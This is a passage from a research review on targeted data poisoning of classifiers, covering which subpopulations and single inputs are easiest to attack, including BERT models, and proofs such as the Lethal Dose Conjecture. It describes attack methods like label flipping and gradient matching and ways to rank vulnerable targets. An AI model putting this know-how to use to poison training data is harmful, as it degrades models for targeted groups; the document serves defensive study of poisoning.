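| MNIST, handwritten 4s and 9s | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish, photos of dogs and fish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron, spam and ordinary email | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
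| Enron without the emails nearest the boundary | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to vulnerability. Poisoning does the most damage to the filtered Enron data, which have the lowest clean error in the table, while Adult has by far the highest clean error and is among the most robust. In the artificial datasets of Rose and colleagues, low accuracy went with groups that were easier to poison because the researchers lowered accuracy by mixing the classes or randomising labels. In other data, the classes can lie close together even when the model is accurate. The Adult row needs some care, though, because the ratios in the table exclude points that the clean model already gets wrong. This makes little difference for most datasets, but for Adult it brings the ratios closer to the added error.

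Suya and colleagues present these relationships as correlations, but they also have some evidence that the factors cause the differences. For a simplified model with one feature and two normally distributed classes, they work out the best possible attack and show that its effect depends on the separation between the classes, their spread and the range of allowed poison. When they varied one factor at a time in the data on handwritten 1s and 7s, vulnerability changed gradually with it.

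In another experiment, they trained a linear model to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better features moved the classes further apart relative to their spread and reduced the damage from poisoning. Each ratio of separation to spread had a correlation of −0.98 with the added error. The researchers expect attacks on groups to depend on these factors and on where the group lies relative to the rest of the population, but they did not test this.

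### How far the account extends

The direct evidence about groups comes from tests of one type of linear model on one real dataset, with the stronger kind of attacker, who can invent features. Suya and colleagues compared their model-targeted attack with label flipping on three clusters of low earners in the Adult dataset. With 1,179 to 1,268 poisoned records, their attack cut an SVM's accuracy on each cluster to zero. Label flipping with the same number of records left accuracies of 31.4%, 2.8% and 15.5%.

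Label flipping did quite well, which suggests that the same geometry matters for a weaker attacker. The researchers think that inventing features gains little in Adult because most of the features are yes-or-no. But label flipping fell short of the stronger attack by a different amount on each cluster, so the ranking of groups could change with the attacker's abilities. The difference between the two attacks may be larger in data with continuous features, such as images.

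The Δ/M argument is harder to apply to neural networks because it assumes that training finds the model with the lowest loss, which nobody can guarantee for a network. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) uses a weaker condition. Training can settle at a target model only if the gradient of the total loss there is zero, so that the effects of the clean and poisoned examples on the weights cancel out.

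For logistic regression, a simple version of their threshold comes from considering only changes that scale all the weights up or down together. If the clean data push towards smaller weights at the target model, the poisoned examples have to push towards larger ones, and each can do so by at most about 0.28. If the average push from the clean data is 0.014, the attacker must add poisoned examples equal to at least 0.014/0.28 = 5% of the clean data, whatever features those examples have. If the clean data push towards larger weights instead, this argument gives no minimum, because a poisoned example with extreme enough features can push towards smaller weights by any amount.

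Lu and colleagues tested their thresholds on models ranging from logistic regression to residual networks, a common type of deep image classifier, and found that an attack could reach its target model only after the amount of poison passed the threshold. Those attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so they do not show which groups can be attacked with little poison. Xu and colleagues developed related measures for single inputs to neural networks, using only information from the clean model.

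Rose and colleagues suggest that their account might still apply inside a neural network. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear and takes as input the representation computed by the earlier layers. If groups keep their relative positions in that representation, those on the edge should still be easier to attack than those in the middle. But training on poisoned data can also change the earlier layers, which can shift the groups' positions.

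Training a network also involves chance. When Suya and colleagues flipped labels to make a small network mistake handwritten 1s for 7s, the error rate varied widely between runs with the same amount of poison and the same starting weights. To compare attacks, they had to fix the starting weights and process the whole dataset at once instead of in random batches. The amount of poison needed to attack a group may therefore vary from one training run to the next.

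A more basic difficulty is that a network's boundary can bend. Gupta and colleagues argue that the earlier work on linear SVMs leaves out this effect of model complexity, which could be large. If the boundary can close around a central group, the network can misclassify that group and still classify its neighbours correctly. Δ then comes almost entirely from the group's own members, and being in the middle protects the group much less.

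## Group size, rarity and the capacity of the model

If a network can change its predictions for one group without changing them for neighbouring groups, only that group's own clean examples counteract the poisoned ones. A group with few examples should then take few poisoned examples to attack. Several theoretical results support this, under assumptions that real models only partly meet. But in experiments on news comments and celebrity photographs, the smallest groups were the hardest to harm.

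### The long tail

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many groups whose sizes differ enormously. Pictures of birds, for example, include a few common species in ordinary poses and many rare species, odd angles and unusual backgrounds. These rare groups are the long tail of the data. Each is a negligible fraction of the dataset, but together they can make up a large share. Feldman's standard example is the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common group is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

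With 50,000 such groups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. If a learner cannot work out the label of such an example from the rest of the data, it can fit the example only by memorising the label. Feldman measures how far a learner memorises example i of a training set S as

$$\Pr\big[M_{S}(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[M_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big],$$

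where M_S is the model trained on all of S and M_{S∖i} is the model trained without that example. If the model gives the recorded label 95% of the time with the example and 10% of the time without it, the value is 0.85.

Some lone examples come from groups so rare that memorising them is useless, because hardly any other members will appear. Others come from groups that make up around one in 50,000 of the population, where memorising the example helps with every later member. A learner can't tell the two cases apart from one example, so it has to memorise both to achieve the lowest error. Feldman calculates that, with ten classes and the Zipf distribution above, a learner that does not fit the lone examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

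Rare kinds of input are convenient targets for an attacker because a lone false label lacks the correct labels that would contradict it in a larger group. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, reports that mislabelled examples and useful examples of rare groups are statistically indistinguishable during training.

A developer could limit memorisation, for example with a stronger penalty on complex models, but error would rise most for small groups. Feldman works through an example in which the large part of a population supplies 50,000 training examples and the small part supplies 10,000, with 5,000 groups in each part. Capping memorisation at 0.5 raises error by about 1.5 percentage points in the large part and about 3.5 in the small part. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives another reason to keep memorisation, which may help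 models combine rare features in new ways.

The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cites image and language experiments that support Feldman's account. It also cautions that nobody knows how well some of the theoretical settings represent typical datasets.

### Local dependence and a majority of labels

A memorised false label harms other people only if the model carries it over to similar inputs. Feldman uses the term coupling when a model's prediction on a training example resembles its predictions on the rest of that example's group. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training examples, have this property when the groups form tight clusters. Feldman proves that some linear classifiers also have it if the data have far more dimensions than examples and the groups are nearly unrelated to one another. He argues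 that neural networks probably have it too, because their last layers behave somewhat like both kinds of classifier.

Jagielski and colleagues use a stronger and simpler assumption. They call a learner locally dependent if it gives one answer for a whole group and bases that answer only on the labels of the group's training examples.

Suppose such a learner has 10,000 clean training examples, and 50 of them belong to a group whose members all earn above $50,000. For each group, the learner picks the answer that makes fewer mistakes on that group's training examples. Before the attack, "above" makes no mistakes on this group and "below" makes 50. The attacker adds 51 records of people in the group, labeled "below". Now "above" makes 51 mistakes and "below" still makes 50, so the learner answers "below" for everyone in the group. Predictions for other groups do not change, because the learner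 never uses one group's labels to decide about another.

The 51 false records equal 0.51% of the clean training set. With only 50, the two answers tie and the result depends on how the learner breaks ties. Existing label errors reduce the number of false records the attacker needs. If 40 of the 50 honest records are labeled "above" and ten are wrongly labeled "below", the attacker needs to add only 31. If the group has no label errors, an attacker who can change existing labels needs to flip 26.

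For a learner of this kind, the number of false records an attacker needs is roughly proportional to the size of the group. A group of 500 takes 501 false records, about ten times as many as the group of 50, but the poisoning ratio α (false records per group member) is just above 1 in both cases.

### The impossibility theorem

Jagielski and colleagues use this argument to prove a theorem about defences. The theorem assumes that the population consists of k non-overlapping groups, that the learner knows which group every input belongs to, and that there are two possible labels. It also assumes that the learner is locally dependent and minimises the number of training errors. Under these assumptions, for any training set of size n, some set of at most n/k poisoned examples makes the learner return a different classifier with probability above 1/2.

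The bound is n/k because the smallest of k groups holds at most n/k examples. The attacker copies that group and flips every label in the copy. The learner cannot resist this, because the combined data would look the same if the flipped labels were the honest ones.

When groups differ in size, the attacker usually needs far fewer than n/k poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up a share w of the population, fewer than 2wn are enough with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2). In the researchers' example, there are 1,000 training examples and five groups, the smallest with a 1% share. The n/k bound is 200 poisoned examples, while the second bound is 20 and holds with probability at least 99.3%.

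The proof has two small flaws. A flipped copy of the group only produces a tie, so the attacker needs one more example to be sure of changing the answer. The exponent also looks too strong. The usual form of the inequality behind it gives wn/3 instead of wn/2, which lowers the guaranteed probability in the example to 96.4%. The conclusion still holds, because the exact binomial probability in that example is about 99.8%.

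The theorem's assumptions matter more than these details. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a real learner may not make decisions for whole groups. If it did, every attack at α = 2 would reduce accuracy on a uniformly labelled group to zero, but no group in their experiments fell that far. The theorem also covers only automatic defences. A person who checks the model on carefully annotated data that include the attacked group could still notice the damage.

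Gupta and colleagues extend the result to attackers who flip existing labels, and to any group rather than only the smallest. They describe local dependence with a number, δ, which is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the learner's predictions on a training example and its predictions on a random member of the same group. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At δ = 0, the model treats the training example and the rest of its group alike.

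Their Theorem 1 concerns a learner with δ = 0 that minimises training errors. They state that if a group's share of the population is γ, an attack of 2γn flips makes the learner misclassify the group with probability 1 − exp(−9γn/5). But such a group has only γn training examples on average, so the attack would have to flip 100 labels in a group expected to have 50 members. The proof only requires flipping more than half of the group's labels, or 26 out of 50 if they all agree at the start. The larger figure comes from a calculation that allows for a group up to four times its expected size. It would be better to state the attack as flipping more than half of the group's labels, which would need no probability.

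The proof also requires that the learner be free to choose the best answer for each group separately, which the definition of δ does not capture. A learner that answers "below" for every input treats all members of every group alike, so its δ is 0, yet no amount of label flipping affects it. A linear model is not free to choose separately for each group either, so it can resist an attack on a central cluster even when it gives all the members the same answer. Gupta and colleagues suspect that larger networks come closer to having this freedom, and their experiments test this.

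### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The majority argument applies only to learners that treat groups separately. The Lethal Dose Conjecture covers learners in general. Under this conjecture, if an input takes n clean examples to learn, roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N defeat any defence, meaning that the chance of a correct answer falls to that of a blind guess (1/k with k labels). The conjecture assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as insert them.

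The intuition comes from sampling. If 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a random sample of 100 contains one poisoned example on average. If a learner needs 100 examples to learn the task, a sample that large will often contain at least one poisoned example.

Wang, Levine and Feizi first test the idea on a problem they call bijection uncovering, in which a learner must match k inputs to k labels, one label per input. The task is like learning the names of k piles of photographs that a model has already sorted perfectly. They also require that swapping two labels throughout the training data swaps the learner's probabilities of answering with them. This symmetry condition rules out a learner that ignores the data and happens to be right.

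When k = 100, the chance that a given input appears at least once among n random examples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% at 69 examples. A learner that has not seen the input can only guess among the labels it has not yet matched, so getting the input right more than half the time takes roughly 70 examples. In general, the number of examples needed is proportional to k.

The attacker swaps the correct label, y₀, with another label, y′, throughout the training data. By the symmetry condition, the poisoned model answers y₀ exactly as often as the clean model would have answered y′. The clean model's probabilities for all 100 labels add up to 1, so at least one label has a probability of 1/100 or less. The attacker picks that label as y′, so the poisoned model does no better on the input than a random guess. In a training set of 10,000, each label has about 100 examples, so the swap relabels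 about 200. That counts as 400 changes, since relabelling an example means removing one and inserting another. The number of clean examples needed grows in proportion to k, and the number of changes grows in proportion to N/k, as the conjecture requires. The constants are left open.

Rarity matters in a harder problem, instance memorisation, in which m inputs have labels unrelated to one another. The learner can learn an input's label only from examples of that input, so it needs on the order of m examples to learn them all. The attacker only has to relabel the copies of one target input, which make up about N/m of the N training examples, or ten when m = 1,000 and N = 10,000. This is an extreme version of Feldman's long tail, and the result is much the same as in the majority argument. If the learner cannot infer an input's label from other inputs, the attacker needs about as many poisoned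 examples of that input as there are honest ones.

An input's position matters as well as its rarity when each of the k classes is a round, bell-shaped cloud of points and the learner assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre. Let d₁ and d₂ be the input's distances from the nearest and second-nearest centres, and let Δ be the total variation distance between two such clouds whose centres are d₂ − d₁ apart. Δ is close to zero when the input is almost midway between two classes. Wang, Levine and Feizi prove that learning the input takes at least on the order of k/Δ clean examples, and that changing on the order of NΔ/k of the N training examples defeats any learner of the kind they consider. An attacker therefore needs to change few examples if there are many classes or if the input lies near a boundary.

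These two bounds do not quite prove the conjecture, which would also require k/Δ examples to be enough for learning. When d₂ − d₁ is small, halving it doubles k/Δ but quadruples the number of examples needed to tell which centre is nearer. N/n can therefore be far smaller than NΔ/k near a boundary, and the attack in the proof would use more poison than the conjecture allows. In later work on whole datasets, Suya and colleagues list bijection uncovering and instance memorisation as the rigorously proved cases.

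Suya and colleagues also argue that the conjecture may make ordinary attacks look too strong. Like a certificate for a single input, it does not account for the need to cause many errors with one poisoned set. An attacker who can only add examples may also be much weaker than one who can remove them too. They compare a defence that splits CIFAR-10 among 500 models and takes a vote with the best known attack on overall accuracy. Once the attacker can poison 0.5% of the data, the defence can no longer guarantee any correct predictions. The attack poisoned 3% of the data and lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 95% to 81%. A much stronger attack might exist, but Suya and colleagues doubt it.

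Another of their experiments shows that vulnerability can change while n stays the same. They trained linear models to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and let the poisoned images have pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum. The damage rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points, although the clean data, and therefore n, did not change. In practice, n is also usually unknown and hard to estimate. The conjecture gives a reason to expect rare cases to be fragile, but it cannot supply a figure for a particular group and attacker.

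### Larger models lose more accuracy

Gupta and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on neural networks and logistic regressions of different sizes. They divided Adult into 63 groups by ethnicity, gender and education, and used 32 groups in CivilComments and nine in CelebA. In each run they flipped labels in one group, retrained the model and measured the target damage. The table compares the largest and smallest models for each dataset.

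| Dataset | Models | Extra target damage, α = 1 | Extra target damage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression and small neural networks | 82% | 89% |
| CivilComments | Four versions of BERT, a language model | 27% | 45% |
| CelebA | ResNets with 18, 50 and 101 layers | 0% | 22% |

The percentages are relative, so if the smallest model for Adult lost 20 points of accuracy at α = 2, the largest would lose about 38. The pattern holds on average but not for every group. At α = 2, DistilBERT was less accurate than the much smaller BERT Tiny on 21 of the 32 groups in CivilComments and at least as accurate on the other 11.

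Jagielski and colleagues found a similar difference earlier. On UTKFace, they compared training only a network's last layer (8,000 parameters) with training all 134 million parameters. At α = 1, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 13 points with last-layer training and 39 with full training. For a BERT model that judged film reviews, training all the layers increased the drop at α = 2 from 6 points to 30. But they formed the clusters from each model's representation, so the worst-hit groups did not contain the same people or reviews across models. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by taking their groups from annotations, which stay the same for every model.

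Both comparisons rely on label flipping, which can make a smaller model look more robust than it is, as the UTKFace attacks with influence functions showed. The experiments are good evidence that larger models follow false labels on a group more closely, but weaker evidence that larger models are more vulnerable to the best available attack.

### Small groups hardly move

Gupta and colleagues found that damage depended on group size. If the models were fully locally dependent, every uniformly labelled group would fall at α = 2, when two thirds of its labels are false, but the smallest groups lost only 4 points on average in CivilComments and 9 in CelebA. Larger groups lost far more. The choice of model hardly mattered for the largest groups, whose losses at α = 2 differed between models by only 2 points in CivilComments and 1 in CelebA.

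Model capacity made the most difference for medium-sized groups. Flipping two thirds of the labels in a group of 314 nontoxic comments that mention Buddhists lowered BERT Tiny's accuracy on the group by 2 points and BERT Medium's by 82. For a larger group, 3,111 toxic comments that mention Black people, no two models differed by more than 22 points. The same tendency was less clear in CelebA, but that dataset has very few medium-sized groups.

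Part of the explanation is that a fixed α gives large groups far more poison. In the 269,037 training comments of CivilComments, α = 2 means the following:

| Group | Training comments | Labels flipped | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, Buddhist | 40 | 27 | 0.01% |
| Nontoxic, Buddhist | 314 | 209 | 0.08% |
| Nontoxic, other religions | 5,541 | 3,694 | 1.4% |
| Nontoxic, female | 31,282 | 20,855 | 7.8% |

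Flipping thousands of labels affects the whole model, so even a rigid model has to change. Twenty-seven flips may be too few to change what the model learns. Yet the number of flips does not explain everything, because the small groups also lost fewer points for each percent of their labels that the attacker flipped. The group of 5,541 lost 79 points on average, or about 1.2 per percent flipped. The group of 314 lost 48 points, or about 0.7 per percent. For the smallest groups, the figure was below 0.1.

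The model may also not represent an annotated group as a separate group. Feldman notes that the groups in his theory need not match human categories, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. A toxic comment about Buddhists probably shares its insults with thousands of other toxic comments, and those are still labelled correctly. A model that relies on the insults is unlikely to learn a separate rule for 40 comments. It may memorise the 27 false labels as exceptions and still classify new comments about Buddhists correctly. *SoK* similarly notes that a model is likely to memorise any example from the tail, but that only some of these examples noticeably affect predictions on test data.

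Results for clusters formed from the model's own representation give some support to this explanation. In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments at α = 2, the five worst-hit clusters in UTKFace lost 34 points on average, compared with 19 for the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age. In Adult, the figures were 37 and 20. For CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues also varied the layer from which they formed the clusters. Clusters based on raw pixels lost 19 points, while those based on the network's last layer lost 33.

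The worst-hit clusters in UTKFace and Adult were small, with 40 and 48 members on average, and they lost 56 and 67 points at α = 2. Jagielski and colleagues also tried dividing the data into 50, 100, 200 or 400 clusters, which changes the typical size eightfold, and saw little significant difference. A group of 40 is therefore not safe simply because it is small, though these results don't prove that small clusters are generally easy to attack, because the researchers looked mainly at the worst-hit ones.

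Gupta and colleagues offer a related explanation for the differences between datasets. They report that when a group makes up 3% of the training set, the largest model can lose up to 80 points in Adult, about 35 in CivilComments and about 25 in CelebA. The model receives the features that define the group as inputs in Adult, can find them in a few words in CivilComments, and has to infer hair colour or age from pixels in CelebA. The CivilComments figure is hard to reconcile with the 79-point average for a group that makes up only 2% of that dataset, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

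### Other differences between small and large groups

The groups Gupta and colleagues used in CivilComments differ in class as well as size. The five smallest, with 29 to 126 training comments, are all toxic, and the five largest are all nontoxic. Toxic comments are the rarer class, so the clean model may already miss many of them, which would limit the target damage. The results for small groups are also noisy, since a group with 40 training comments would have only about 20 in the test set.

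The attack also works differently across datasets. Every member of a CivilComments group has the same label, so the flipped labels all train the model to give the same wrong answer. CelebA's groups are defined by traits such as hair colour and age, and they can include both men and women. The attack relabels men as women and women as men. To misclassify the whole group, the model has to reverse its gender predictions for these people alone, which is much harder than predicting the same label for all of them. Jagielski and colleagues instead gave all the poisoned examples in a group a single label. Some of the resistance in CelebA may therefore come from the choice of false labels, regardless of group size.

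### How the findings on size fit together

Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between a group's size and how hard it is to attack, and Gupta and colleagues found that damage increases with group size, neither of which the majority argument predicts.

| Measure | Prediction for a fully locally dependent learner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples needed for 50% error | Increase in proportion to group size | No strong correlation (linear SVM, Rose and colleagues) |
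| Target damage at α = 2 | Same for groups of every size | Increases with size (neural networks, Gupta and colleagues) |

The two results are easier to reconcile with each other than with the theory. Suppose group size makes no difference to attack difficulty, and 300 poisoned examples are enough to cause 50% error in either a group of 100 or a group of 1,000. An attacker then needs α = 3 for the small group but only α = 0.3 for the large one. An experiment at α = 2 would therefore cause at least 50% error in the large group but not in the small one. Gupta and colleagues saw the same pattern.

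This shows that the findings are compatible, but they may have different causes. Rose and colleagues studied a linear model and an attacker who can invent features. In their account, the attacker can need less poison to harm a large group on the edge of the data than a small one in the middle. Gupta and colleagues studied neural networks and flipped labels, and there the cause may be that the model never learns a separate rule for a small group.

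A direct test would give groups of different sizes the same number of poisoned examples in the same network. An attacker who adds records could insert 209 mislabeled comments alongside the 40 toxic comments about Buddhists, or about five for each real one. That would match the number of labels flipped in the group of 314. Flipping alone could not reach that number, because the smaller group has only 40 labels to flip. Neither Gupta and colleagues nor Jagielski and colleagues ran this test, because both set the amount of poison relative to the size of the group. It therefore remains unclear whether small groups in a neural network are good targets for an attacker who can insert a fixed number of examples.

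Gupta and colleagues conclude that complex models are more susceptible "particularly in cases involving underrepresented subpopulations". This seems to conflict with their finding that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible. The two are easier to reconcile if "underrepresented" refers to groups like the 314 comments about Buddhists, which make up about 0.1% of the training set and were safe in BERT Tiny but not in BERT Medium. The size at which a group becomes vulnerable seems to fall as models grow, at least over this range. If that continues, groups that were too small to poison in these experiments could be vulnerable in larger models.

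## Predicting vulnerability before any attack

Model loss difference ranks groups well for linear models, but it is awkward to use as a forecast. To compute it, Rose and colleagues had to build target models that misclassified each group. They did this by training on flipped labels, which comes close to carrying out the attack. An attacker choosing which group to target, or a developer deciding what to protect, would prefer a ranking that needs only a clean model.

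The best evidence on whether vulnerability can be predicted before an attack concerns single inputs rather than groups. It comes from Xu and colleagues, whose attacks on aeroplane pictures were mentioned earlier. Their September 2026 revision of the study reverses one finding of the first version, *Not All Samples Are Equal* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

### How much single inputs differ

Xu and colleagues took 100 aeroplane pictures from the CIFAR-10 test set and tried to make a network assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, which gave 900 pairs of picture and wrong class. They attacked each pair eight times with different starting weights. Their attack, gradient matching, alters 1% of the training images too slightly for a person to notice and leaves the labels correct. Training on the altered images pushes the network's weights toward misclassifying the chosen picture. An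 attack succeeds only if the network assigns the picture to the intended wrong class.

On average, 78.94% of the attacks succeeded, but success varied so widely between pairs that this average is a poor predictor of the result for any one picture.

### Four measures from clean training

The measure that Xu and colleagues rely on most is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). They train a model M times from different starting weights, for N passes (epochs) through the clean data each time, and record the prediction for the input x after every epoch. EPA is the share of these predictions that match the true label y:

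$$\text{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=y\}.$$

Suppose the input is a picture of a cat and the model is trained twice, for five epochs each time. In one run it predicts dog, cat, cat, cat, cat, and in the other dog, dog, cat, dog, cat. Six of the ten predictions are correct, so EPA is 0.6. Both finished models classify the picture correctly, so their final accuracy does not show that their predictions changed during training.

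EPA requires the true label, which a developer may not have for new inputs. The dominant prediction score (DPS) replaces it with whichever label the models gave most often:

$$\text{DPS}(x)=\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x)=k\}.$$

For the cat, DPS is also 0.6. If the models had predicted "dog" nine times out of ten, EPA would be 0.1 and DPS 0.9, because DPS doesn't reflect whether consistent predictions are right or wrong. Such errors are rare among the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, where the most frequently predicted label was wrong for only nine.

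Neither score depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. Poisoning distance, δ, does. It starts from the clean model's weights, w_c, and asks how large a single step would make the model answer with the attacker's class, y_p:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0: f(x;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_p\},\qquad g=\nabla_w\,\ell(f(x;w_c),y_p).$$

The gradient g gives the direction of the step, and δ is its length in multiples of g. For a linear classifier with hinge loss and score s = w·x, a step of one g changes the score by ‖x‖², so δ equals |s|/‖x‖². An input with a score of 2 and ‖x‖² = 10 has a δ of 0.2. In this linear case, δ is a rescaled distance from the decision boundary, and the other training examples affect it only through the clean model's weights.

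The last measure, τ, is a lower bound on the amount of poison. It applies the threshold of Lu and colleagues to the model w_p that this single step produces:

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g(D_c)\rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}.$$

Here g(D_c) is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at w_p, c is the number of classes and W is the Lambert function, the inverse of t·eᵗ. As in the earlier logistic regression version, τ is the clean data's push towards smaller weights divided by the maximum push back from one poisoned example. That maximum is about 1.10 for ten classes, and τ is expressed as a share of the clean data. Xu and colleagues print the denominator as W(c − 1/e), apparently by mistake. Using their printed version would make every value for CIFAR-10 about a third lower but would not change the ranking.

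Like the earlier bounds, τ applies to only one target model, and for neural networks, reaching τ is necessary but not sufficient for an attack to succeed. For the wrong class that was hardest to make the model assign to aeroplanes, τ averaged 0.24% of the data, yet 43% of attacks failed even with four times that amount.

EPA takes the most computation because it requires many training runs, 100 in the main experiment, but the same runs score every test image. The other two measures require only trained models. For one image and one set of weights, computing all nine values of δ took 1.3 seconds and all nine values of τ about 30 seconds, while training a network from scratch for an attack took up to 100 minutes.

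### The extremes on CIFAR-10

To test EPA, Xu and colleagues picked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten classes. They attacked each image eight times towards each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 72,000 attacks with 1% poison. For aeroplanes, the attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images, which the models classified steadily, and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones. For cars, attacks succeeded 22% of the time on an image with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on one with 0.6775, and 99% on one with 0.0275.

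The difference was small for cats and dogs, which were easy to poison whatever their EPA. The amount of poison probably explains this. With 1% poison, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time at high EPA and 99% at low EPA. With 0.1% poison, they succeeded 26% of the time at high EPA and 66% at low EPA.

An attack on a steady target can use much more poison and still succeed only about as often as an attack on an unsteady one. In a smaller test on ten images from each end of the ranking, attacks on the unsteady images succeeded 70% of the time with 0.1% poison. Attacks on the steady images succeeded 72.5% of the time with 5% poison, fifty times as much.

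The clean model already misclassifies some low-EPA images, which could inflate the difference. A second experiment avoided this problem by using only targets that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. The researchers took a network trained on other images and retrained only its last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. They computed EPA from the model's confidence instead of from whether its predictions were correct. The feature collision attack succeeded on 1.2% of high-EPA targets and 28.4% of low-EPA ones. For a stronger attack, bullseye polytope, the rates were 49.8% and 94.7%.

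### Weaknesses of the measures

These comparisons leave out the 90% of images between the two extremes. When Xu and colleagues sampled 200 aeroplane images at random, the correlation between EPA and attack success was only −0.144 for gradient matching and −0.511 for bullseye polytope. Squared, these figures mean that a linear prediction from EPA would explain about 2% and 26% of the variation in attack success. DPS did worse, with correlations of −0.095 and −0.390. In a sample of 200, a correlation weaker than about 0.14 is hard to distinguish from zero. For gradient matching, EPA's correlation is just above that threshold and DPS's is below it.

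Prediction may be difficult partly because gradient matching with 1% poison usually succeeds, which leaves little variation to predict. Success rates for images in the middle of the EPA ranking also depend on the attack. In a small test on another network, VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded on these images 97% of the time for one wrong class and 78% for another, while bullseye polytope succeeded 3% and 0% of the time. No single EPA cut-off would therefore separate safe images from vulnerable ones under both attacks.

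The finding that changed between versions concerns TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. The first version reported that EPA predicted vulnerability there, based on the four highest-scoring and four lowest-scoring images in one class. With gradient matching and one choice of wrong class, the attack succeeded on 19% of the high-EPA images and 81% of the low-EPA ones. In the revision, those rates are 66% and 25%, and the order is also reversed in two of the other three comparisons. This leaves only one dataset on which EPA has so far predicted vulnerability. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure on TinyImageNet to underfitting, arguing that with only 500 training images per class, predictions during training are too noisy to reveal much about the input.

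δ and τ, the two measures that depend on the attacker's class, also have a mixed record. For each of ten true classes, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong classes that were easiest and hardest to induce. The average δ was lower for the easiest class in eight of the ten cases, as was the average τ, but neither was lower for horses. Random guessing would get at least eight of ten right about 5% of the time. The measures look more useful among images with similar EPA, where they separated easy targets from hard ones better than EPA did.

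Another test compared EPA with the finished model's confidence in the true label, which any developer can check. The researchers attacked two sets of aeroplane images to make the network classify them as birds. Final confidence averaged 0.9985 in the first set and 0.9999 in the second, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of the first and 91% of the second. EPA was correctly lower for the more vulnerable second set, at 0.9249 compared with 0.9955 for the first. Over 40 epochs, those scores amount to three wrong answers in every training run for the second set and one every five or six runs for the first.

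Final confidence was not a useful predictor here, but it hardly varied because the researchers had included only images with confidence above 0.98 in the second set. The test shows that behaviour during training carries information that final confidence lacks. Confidence might still be useful across the full range of images.

### Why clean accuracy fails for groups

Rose and colleagues found no strong correlation between how hard a group is to attack and the clean model's accuracy or loss on that group. This seems to contradict the results for EPA, since both studies test whether inputs that a clean model handles badly are easier to poison. However, the studies differ in at least three ways: whether the target is an input or a group, the type of model, and whether the measure covers all of training or only its end.

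Xu and colleagues argue that distance from the decision boundary is a natural measure for a linear model but does not account for the complex training of a neural network. This cannot fully explain why the measure fails, because Rose and colleagues found that related measures also failed for linear models when the targets were groups.

Research on single predictions also suggests that a model's confidence is related to vulnerability. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) estimated the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a prediction, using simple text classifiers with convex losses. The size of this set correlated with the model's predicted probability, though each measure carried information that the other lacked. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) reports a similar correlation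 when the examples are relabeled instead of removed, which is closer to label flipping. In the last-layer experiment by Xu and colleagues, which used a linear classifier on fixed features, average confidence during training still separated easy targets from hard ones.

| Target | Linear or convex models | Neural networks trained in full |
|---|---|---|
| Single input | Predicted probability correlates with the number of examples to remove (Yang and colleagues); confidence during training separates the extremes (Xu and colleagues) | EPA separates the extremes on CIFAR-10 but not on TinyImageNet (Xu and colleagues) |
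| Group | Clean accuracy and loss do not correlate strongly with attack difficulty (Rose and colleagues) | No direct test |

The left-hand column suggests that the step from inputs to groups matters more than the type of model, but the comparison is rough. Removing examples is a different attack from adding them. Xu and colleagues also compared extremes, while Rose and colleagues looked at all groups that needed poison. A correlation across random groups could be weak even if the extremes differed sharply, as it was for random aeroplanes.

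Behaviour during training may also matter. Rose and colleagues measured only the finished model, and many groups with perfect clean accuracy differed greatly in how hard they were to attack. Xu and colleagues found much the same with final confidence. Nobody knows whether EPA would have distinguished the groups that clean accuracy could not.

Inputs that a model has learned well can be more or less vulnerable than others, depending on the attacker's aim. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied recommender systems in which fake users promote an item. The users whose behaviour the model fitted best were more likely to receive the promoted item, probably because the model also learned the false associations around them better. Defenders who assumed that well-learned inputs are safe would protect the wrong users in this case.

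### From inputs to groups

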